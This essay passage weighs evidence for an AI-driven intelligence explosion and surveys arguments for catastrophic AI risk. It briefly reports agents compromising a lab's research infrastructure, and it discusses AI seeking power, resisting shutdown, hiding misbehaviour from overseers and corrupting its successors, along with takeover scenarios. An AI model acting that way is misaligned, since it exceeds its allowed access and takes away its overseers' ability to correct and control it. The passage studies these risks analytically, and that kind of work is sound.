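There is a real dispute about how to convert one speed into the other. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fivefold acceleration of labour would probably be enough, and cites a model by the AI Futures Project that implies about eightfold. Suppose that progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed. A fourfold gain in labour then speeds up progress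 by these amounts:

| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress with a fourfold labour speed-up |
|---|---|
| 5-fold (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times as fast |
| 8-fold (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times as fast |
| 40-fold (Anthropic) | 1.3 times as fast |

All three figures are below two, so the dispute matters less for 2026 than for later years. If labour became 40 times as fast, then under the same assumption progress would double using Anthropic's conversion and increase nearly fivefold using Redwood Research's.

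Outside checks have not settled the matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal evidence but then, to avoid helping its competitors, redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to combine it.

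### What AI researchers expect

Researchers close to this work might know more than the published figures show. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

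Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. This is limited support for the singularity hypothesis, because someone can rank an event among the gravest risks while thinking it unlikely, and 16 of the interviews also included technical doubts about explosive growth.

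The main division was between researchers at companies and those at universities. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as the difficulty of coming up with new ideas or recognising good ones. Fifteen interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

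Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false. Some interviewees replied that believers tend to join the companies, and that the companies also need to impress investors. One said that a person at a university who talked about an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both explanations are plausible, so agreement within either group is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

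The sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, about one in seven of whom agreed, and found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviews also took place before most of the growth in AI's share of the work. The definition they gave participants described an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining "exponential growth in AI capabilities", in which each generation arrives faster than the last. It did not distinguish a constant percentage growth rate from a rising one, the distinction that matters most to Thorstad's objection.

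### Different readings of the same facts

Better information might not bring the two sides together. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. The report describes four:

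- **Explosion.** AI does more and more of the research, which becomes ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times as productive, and each bottleneck soon gives way.
- **Fizzle.** AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to drive further improvement, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks, while others that it can't do limit the whole. (The name comes from a rule in computing, which is the same arithmetic as Thorstad's ten-hour example.)
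- **Expanding pie.** Whenever AI takes over one kind of task, researchers find that progress needs some new contribution that only people can make.

Anthropic's trouble with code review fits at least three of these views. Someone who expects Amdahl's law to dominate would see it as a lasting limit. Someone who expects an explosion would see it as temporary, and Anthropic already has an automated reviewer that, by the company's own analysis, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Someone who holds the expanding-pie view would expect people to move on from review to another job that AI can't do.

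Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not be able to resolve the dispute in advance, because each side can explain why a contrary result is only temporary. I think this is right about any single observation but too pessimistic about a long series. Sceptics should become less confident if one bottleneck after another gives way within months, and believers should become less confident if the same few bottlenecks remain after several generations of AI systems.

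### A higher rate or a rising one

There is fairly strong evidence from the laboratories that AI is speeding up AI research. AI may also have raised the rate at which AI improves, though the size of that effect is uncertain. Neither effect establishes a feedback loop in which better AI produces still better AI and the rate keeps rising.

Suppose software efficiency doubles every nine months when people do all the research, and AI then makes the research twice as fast. The next doubling takes 4.5 months. If the three after it also take 4.5 months each, progress has accelerated once and become steady again. If they take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, the growth rate is rising, at about the pace that Chan and colleagues' central estimates imply. The first 4.5-month doubling is the same in both cases.

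The growth rate can also jump for other reasons. Epoch AI estimates that growth on its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, a change that came with reasoning models. This was ten months before Claude Code was released, when Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code. The growth rate has therefore nearly doubled at least once without AI doing much of the research, and a speed-up in 2026 could also come partly from new methods or more chips.

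Even several rises in a row could be mistaken for the start of an explosion, because the spread of automation itself accelerates growth. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1.3$, each doubling of software efficiency needs 2.46 times as much research as the last. If AI is still taking over the work, so quickly that research labour quadruples while efficiency doubles once, the growth rate rises by 63%. But once AI does all the work, each doubling of efficiency only doubles the labour, and growth slows down.

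### How soon an observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer would need to distinguish accelerating progress in AI software from steady progress. The observer sees every improvement and exactly when it arrives. Improvements arrive at a constant average rate if progress is steady, while each one raises the arrival rate by a fixed percentage if progress is accelerating. The observer knows the starting rate and that percentage, and decides once between the two cases, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever is true.

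If every improvement multiplies capability by $1+h$, the number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{3.19}{\ell^{2/3}}, \qquad \ell = (\lambda-\beta)\ln(1+h)$$

when $\ell$, the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement, is small. Evidence builds up roughly with the cube of $n$, because each gap between improvements differs more from the steady case than the gap before it.

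Li and colleagues' illustration uses Chan and colleagues' central estimates and an initial growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. "Time left" means the average time until the formula reaches infinity.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average wait | Rise in capability by then | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 10.1 months |
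| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000-fold | about 8 days |

An observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the time remains if improvements are small and frequent, but only when the explosion is nearly over if they are large and rare. Anthropic thinks most progress is incremental and that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, which would favour the upper rows. But the size of an improvement is a free parameter in the model, and nothing in laboratory records corresponds to it directly.

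A weaker loop takes longer to detect. If $\lambda - \beta$ is 0.05 instead of 0.39 and improvements are still 1% each, the formula gives about 510 improvements before detection. These would take about 29 months and raise capability about 160-fold. There would be more time to respond, since capability would not reach infinity for over eight more years.

If the loop is strong, waiting for proof can leave too little time to respond. When each improvement is a doubling, a response that takes a year has to begin while the expected time to the next doubling is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. In the illustration, the expected time starts at 4.5 months, so it would already be too late to meet that standard.

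Real observers are worse off in most respects. They see product releases and incomplete records instead of every improvement. They don't know the normal rate exactly, and Li and colleagues expect that this would increase the number of improvements needed to about 1.6 times as many. They also don't know when an acceleration would begin, whereas the test assumes that it starts with the first observation. The test can detect only that the rate is rising, which could also happen without a self-sustaining loop if a laboratory kept adding chips.

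### Evidence that would count

The most useful measurement would be how long each doubling of software efficiency takes, after correcting for growth in computing power. Several doublings, each faster than the last, would support the singularity hypothesis, especially if they came after AI had taken over nearly all the research. A doubling time that fell once and then held steady or lengthened would count against it.

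| Laboratory record | Pattern that favours the hypothesis | Pattern that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent work and research results | Results keep speeding up as agent work grows | Agent work grows manyfold while results come at the same pace |
| Tasks that only people can do | They keep shrinking as a share of the research | The share stops falling, or new human tasks replace the old ones |
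| Time to develop each new generation of AI | Keeps getting shorter | Stays at many months despite extensive automation |
| Size of the gains from each generation | Holds up over many generations | Shrinks faster than AI adds research labour |

Activity figures could help if companies published them alongside results. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much less computing power a company needs to train a model to the same standard, and how it divides its computing between experiments designed by people and experiments designed by AI. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If AI agents could keep making such improvements for less, even as the easy ones ran out, that would be direct evidence about returns to research.

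Interruptions to training could also show how much AI research depends on computing power. OpenAI sharply cut one kind of training in July 2026 after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its Astra model, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by a further 59% in a week. About 85% of that fall came from OpenAI moving computing power to other models. OpenAI published how the computing power moved but not how fast the research advanced, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents found ways to make progress with fewer experiments or had to wait.

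## Whether arguments for catastrophic risk need a singularity

The singularity hypothesis is the first premise of a well-known argument that AI may cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If that argument depends on explosive growth, Thorstad's objections weaken it too. Other arguments reach a similar conclusion while assuming much less growth, and his objections weaken them less.

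### The Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument

Thorstad credits the best-known argument to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Self-improving AI becomes superintelligent within minutes to years.
2. Because this happens so fast, one project gets far enough ahead to dominate the world.
3. Its system has "cognitive superpowers" and forms a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.
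4. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), so the system's goals may be bad for people.
5. Most goals give a system reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown (the instrumental convergence thesis), so it would probably come into conflict with people.
6. Unless people take significant corrective measures, an existential catastrophe may soon follow.

Steps 4 and 5 concern motives and would be just as plausible if AI improved slowly. Fast growth supports steps 2 and 3, and the timing in step 6 ("soon").

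Suppose the leading project is three months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader's system is 19% more capable if capability doubles every year, eight times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. These leads don't require accelerating growth. The multiple stays the same if the doubling time is constant, and keeps increasing if growth accelerates.

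Fast growth also makes it easier to believe that the winning system could overpower everyone else, since a system only slightly above the human level would face billions of people with their own computers and weapons. And fast growth leaves people little time to react. Bostrom acknowledges that a slower takeoff would give rivals more time to compete and everyone more time to learn about AI and respond to it.

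Even if a singularity occurred, the argument for catastrophic risk would need further premises. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* lists six conditions for a fast catastrophe: a superintelligent system exists, it has the right knowledge, it quickly acquires whatever knowledge is missing, it quickly turns that knowledge into control over something dangerous, this control makes it capable of catastrophe, and it misuses that capability. If the missing knowledge can come only from slow laboratory experiments, the fast route fails at the third condition, however intelligent the system is.

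### Three hurdles without a singularity

Thorstad commends attempts to argue for existential risk without a singularity, but thinks they face three hurdles that the original argument avoided:

1. **Dominance.** If powerful AI emerges slowly, why would one system come to rule the world?
2. **Ability.** If AI systems lack overwhelming powers, how could they cause an existential catastrophe? Thorstad notes that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of one.
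3. **Urgency.** If the danger is distant, why act now? Safety research on today's systems may not apply to later ones, and later generations may have more knowledge, more money and fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

The dominance hurdle matters only to arguments that need a single ruling system. Several of the newer ones don't.

### AI systems that seek power

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, one of which is about power-seeking. The most detailed version of that argument, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), has six premises and a deadline of 2070.

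The first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. The second is that people will have strong incentives to build them. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some of these systems will seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and the sixth is that this will be an existential catastrophe.

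In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Small changes in the probability of each premise can produce a change of this size. If each premise has a probability of 61%, given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is about 5%. If each has a probability of 69%, it is about 11%.

Carlsmith's argument assumes very little about growth. He lists five kinds of dramatic takeoff, including an intelligence explosion, and relies on none of them. But his 5% risk estimate allows for them, so a reader who rules out an explosion should probably choose a somewhat lower figure.

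Carlsmith avoids the dominance hurdle by allowing for many competing AI systems. No single person or institution rules the world, but people still control what happens to chimpanzees. Similarly, people could lose control to many AI systems without any one of them being in charge. Carlsmith calls the human position "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and also drive most scientific, technological and economic growth.

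The ability hurdle is harder to clear. Thorstad points out that Carlsmith replaces superpowers with more mundane abilities, such as hacking, making money, influencing people and getting access to weapons. He thinks much more argument is needed to get from these to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith concedes part of this, noting that it is a substantial step from seeking power to getting it, and that future defences would be better and might use AI themselves. A gap in intelligence doesn't guarantee control either. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

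*The Problem*, an online essay, argues that AI probably won't stay at the level of the best human scientists for long, because connecting more chips is easier than enlarging the human birth canal. This answer to the ability hurdle reintroduces a claim about growth, which needs its own support.

A better answer is that AI systems wouldn't need superpowers if people had already handed them most of the economy. People might stop doing so after seeing AI misbehave, but Carlsmith gives three reasons why such warnings might not be enough. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. More capable systems may misbehave less often where people can catch them, which would make an unsolved problem look solved. And some developers may go ahead anyway for profit or power, which puts pressure on the cautious ones. Warnings about climate change have not stopped it from getting worse, although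 scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

This makes the fifth premise possible without a singularity, but doesn't show that the premise is likely. Society has failed to stop many harms that were far from existential.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that involves no jump in capabilities and no coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and people spend much of that income on what they want.

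If AI does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, the dependence ends. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and the winners can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. For a time people might become richer while losing influence. Later, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy, leaving many unable to afford necessities.

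The argument requires AI that can compete with people in almost every role. Such AI would need a very broad range of abilities but not a very high level of ability, and Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human general intelligence. So none of his five reasons rules this scenario out. A constant or even falling growth rate would be enough, as long as AI eventually took over the work.

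No system has to dominate, so the first hurdle no longer applies. The ability hurdle changes because no AI system has to defeat anyone. Kulveit and colleagues instead have to show that people would fail to stop the process and couldn't reverse it later.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks they haven't shown this. In their scenario, feedback only makes matters worse, but historically people have also resisted new technologies, organised against them and changed course. Jedlička finds it sociologically implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects major conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened.

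Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that citizens might try to protect their jobs through politics, but that companies would use their growing wealth to oppose them. This is a reason to expect that resistance will be difficult, but not that it will fail in every country. The conflict that Jedlička predicts could stop the process or do great damage of its own.

If some essential tasks remained that only people could do, the people doing them would keep their bargaining power, and their slower work would limit an intelligence explosion. Evidence that such bottlenecks will last therefore counts against both gradual disempowerment and the singularity hypothesis.

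The problem may be urgent because the process could start before AI can do most jobs. If firms and workers expect automation, they may stop investing in human skills, which makes automation more attractive. Waiting would also make it harder to respond, since people would be losing the political and economic influence they need to do so.

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, assume considerably more growth. World research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of mental work AI can do grows hundreds of times faster. Once AI does as much of this work as people do, they argue, the combined total will start to grow at roughly the AI rate. They think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

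That requires progress about ten times as fast as before, which is also the limit in Thorstad's ten-hour example. His case against sustained explosive growth is therefore only a partial answer to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who could be right even if progress then held steady at the higher rate.

To show why speed alone is dangerous, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the US government had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been quite different and far riskier.

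Many of the dangers they list don't involve AI with bad goals. A small group of people could use obedient AI to take over, or someone could use AI to develop biological weapons or swarms of armed drones. In the first case, the dominance hurdle applies to a group of people instead of a machine. If technology advances at ten times the old pace, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. That is a large advantage, but rivals could reduce it by copying, stealing or buying the same technology.

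Thorstad's comparison with nuclear weapons works well against the weapons scenarios, because a new weapon could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing an existential catastrophe. It works less well against a dictatorship, which could be an existential catastrophe without destroying anything if it lasted. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If AI replaced those people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a dictatorship might be much harder to remove. This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't show that such a regime would be permanent.

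MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for acting early because some solutions will not be available later. Companies and governments may agree to share power while nobody knows who will end up with it, but whoever gains it will have little reason to agree afterwards. Thorstad partly accepts a related proposal, in which AI companies promise in advance to redistribute profits above a certain level. He thinks such promises would still be important without a singularity, but less urgent and less valuable.

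### Why urgency is now easier to defend

When Thorstad began planning his paper around 2021, it was reasonable to think very capable AI was decades away. He cites two 2016 surveys in which the median researcher gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2050 and within 40 years, respectively. By late 2026, however, AI systems were already completing some day-long software tasks and leading part of Anthropic's research.

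The urgency hurdle has therefore fallen. If dangerous systems may arrive within years, it is harder to justify leaving the problem to later generations. These systems are also more likely to resemble today's, so current safety research is more likely to apply to them. Some of the warning signs Carlsmith described in 2021 have also appeared. He had in mind AI systems that lie to people, break out of contained environments or gain access without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they compromised its research infrastructure.

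However, early arrival doesn't make either of the other two conditions more likely, namely that one system would dominate and that a given set of abilities would be enough to disempower everyone.

### Why a limited speed-up could still be dangerous

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson claim that the weak singularity hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one. Thorstad said in an interview with Into AI Safety that people use the word "weak" to backpedal from what defenders of the hypothesis originally claimed. He may be right about the history of the debate, but what the weak hypothesis describes could still be dangerous.

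Ord gives four reasons to worry about AI that speeds up AI research, none of which depends on growth to infinity. The first is that such AI would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. Suppose AI makes research on capabilities four times as fast and research on safety twice as fast. After one year, developers would have made four years' worth of progress on capabilities and two on safety, while laws and public understanding might have advanced by only one.

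Society would also learn less from intermediate systems. If a company releases a new model every four months and capability doubles in that time, people see ten models on the way to a thousandfold rise and can learn from the faults of each. If capability instead doubles every month, each model is 16 times as capable as the last, and the third exceeds a thousandfold rise.

Ord's other reasons are that one AI system with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and that the leader's advantage over a rival a few months behind would grow. The second of these connects to the Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument, since even a temporary burst of growth could make dominance more likely.

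These reasons support Kirk-Giannini and Davidson up to a point. A limited speed-up could cause most of the same problems with oversight and preparation, but whether it is "nearly as worrying" depends on how far it goes. If capabilities levelled off after an eightfold rise, safety research and institutions could catch up, and AI systems might never acquire overwhelming powers. A thousandfold rise would leave much less room for recovery.

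### Precautions at low probability

Someone who thinks a singularity unlikely may still want precautions against one, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. The usual test compares expected benefits with costs. If $p$ is the probability of a singularity, $q$ the chance that it would cause a catastrophe, $e$ the share of that risk a precaution removes, $L$ the loss and $C$ the cost in the same units, the precaution is worthwhile when

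$$p \times q \times e \times L > C$$

Suppose a singularity has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. Into AI Safety estimated that funders spent about $180 million on AI safety in 2024. Thorstad says effective charities can save a life for $5,000, so the same money could save 36,000 people. The last column of the table shows how much of the risk the safety spending would have to remove to save as many people in expectation.

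| Probability of a singularity | Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Share of the risk to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 160 million | 1 part in 4,400 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 16 million | 1 part in 440 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 800,000 | 1 part in 22 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001% | 8,000 | more than all of it |

At either 2% or 20%, a fairly small reduction in risk would justify the spending. A reader can therefore share Thorstad's low confidence in the singularity hypothesis and still support precautions, unless that confidence is extremely low.

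If AI could cause a catastrophe without a singularity, it matters less whether the probability of a singularity is 2% or 20%. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from AI is 10% if a singularity occurs and 1% if it doesn't. The total risk is then about 1.2% for someone who gives a singularity a 2% chance, and 2.8% for someone who gives it a 20% chance. The second person's probability of a singularity is ten times as high, but their total risk is only 2.4 times as high.

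Thorstad mainly objects that the money has good alternative uses. He says that effective altruists, who try to do the most good with each donation, have moved hundreds of millions of dollars or more a year from saving lives now to AI safety. People still die of preventable diseases, and the evidence for treating and preventing those diseases is much better than for AI safety work. The calculation has no measured value for $e$. For someone who starts at 2%, if safety spending has only a 1 in 10 chance of working, it must remove one part in 44 of the risk when it does work.

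The value of $e$ could even be negative. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that, under certain assumptions, safety measures are dangerous. Its central example is a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually, so equipment that helps them get higher only makes the fall worse. Similarly, safety measures might allow developers to build more powerful AI before it fails. The argument assumes that failure is unavoidable. It also seems to apply mainly to measures that make AI safe enough to develop further, and much less to limits on how powerful AI may become.

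Some defenders of precaution add the value of all future generations, which makes the stakes vastly larger. Thorstad replies that they must then also assume that existential risk will fall dramatically if humanity survives the present danger. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Removing all of it for this century adds, on average, just one century to humanity's future, because later centuries remain just as dangerous. If the risk instead falls ten-thousandfold after this century, removing it now adds about 10,000 centuries.

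According to Thorstad, the most popular explanation for why the risk would fall so far is that extremely intelligent AI will protect us from every other danger, and that explanation requires a singularity. Someone can therefore argue for catastrophic risk without a singularity but still rely on one to explain why reducing the risk is so valuable. The table avoids this problem because it counts only people alive now.

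Thorstad also discusses the objection that large enough stakes can make any probability decisive, however tiny. Under most standard decision theories, a one in a quadrillion chance of a large enough benefit is better than a certain million dollars. He isn't sure whether to reject this conclusion, because the theories that avoid it have their own problems. A 2% probability is far larger than one in a quadrillion. So is the chance that the $180 million would prevent a catastrophe, which is about 1 in 220,000 if the spending does only as much good as giving to the charities. The argument's weakness at 2% is the poor evidence about what the spending achieves.

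The objection that money is needed elsewhere is also weaker against rules for AI companies than against donations. Ord's suggestions include monitoring, limits on how much capabilities may increase each month, and pauses when they reach certain levels. Such rules would still have drawbacks, including slower progress on useful technology, but most of the money for them wouldn't come from malaria programmes. Into AI Safety put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $150 billion, more than 800 times its estimate of safety spending.

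### Resilience without a forecast of superintelligence

Some precautions make sense whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) brings together people who expect very fast progress and people who don't. They agree on precautions that include independent audits, more openness from developers, keeping AI from running critical systems on its own, and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

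The second group takes its name from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting like a new species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop a similar view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Making AI systems pursue the right goals is only one of the defences they favour.

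They don't dismiss recursive self-improvement, and they plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, faster drug discovery would do little good if clinical trials still took years, so they want to find out how to make testing faster too.

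Resilience deals best with dangers that develop slowly enough for institutions to respond, such as misuse, smaller accidents and the gradual loss of human influence. It is less reassuring against the scenario in the Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument, where one system would overpower every institution at once. Between these extremes, its value depends on whether institutions can respond in time. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a reform that takes five years would arrive after fifty years' worth of progress at the old pace.
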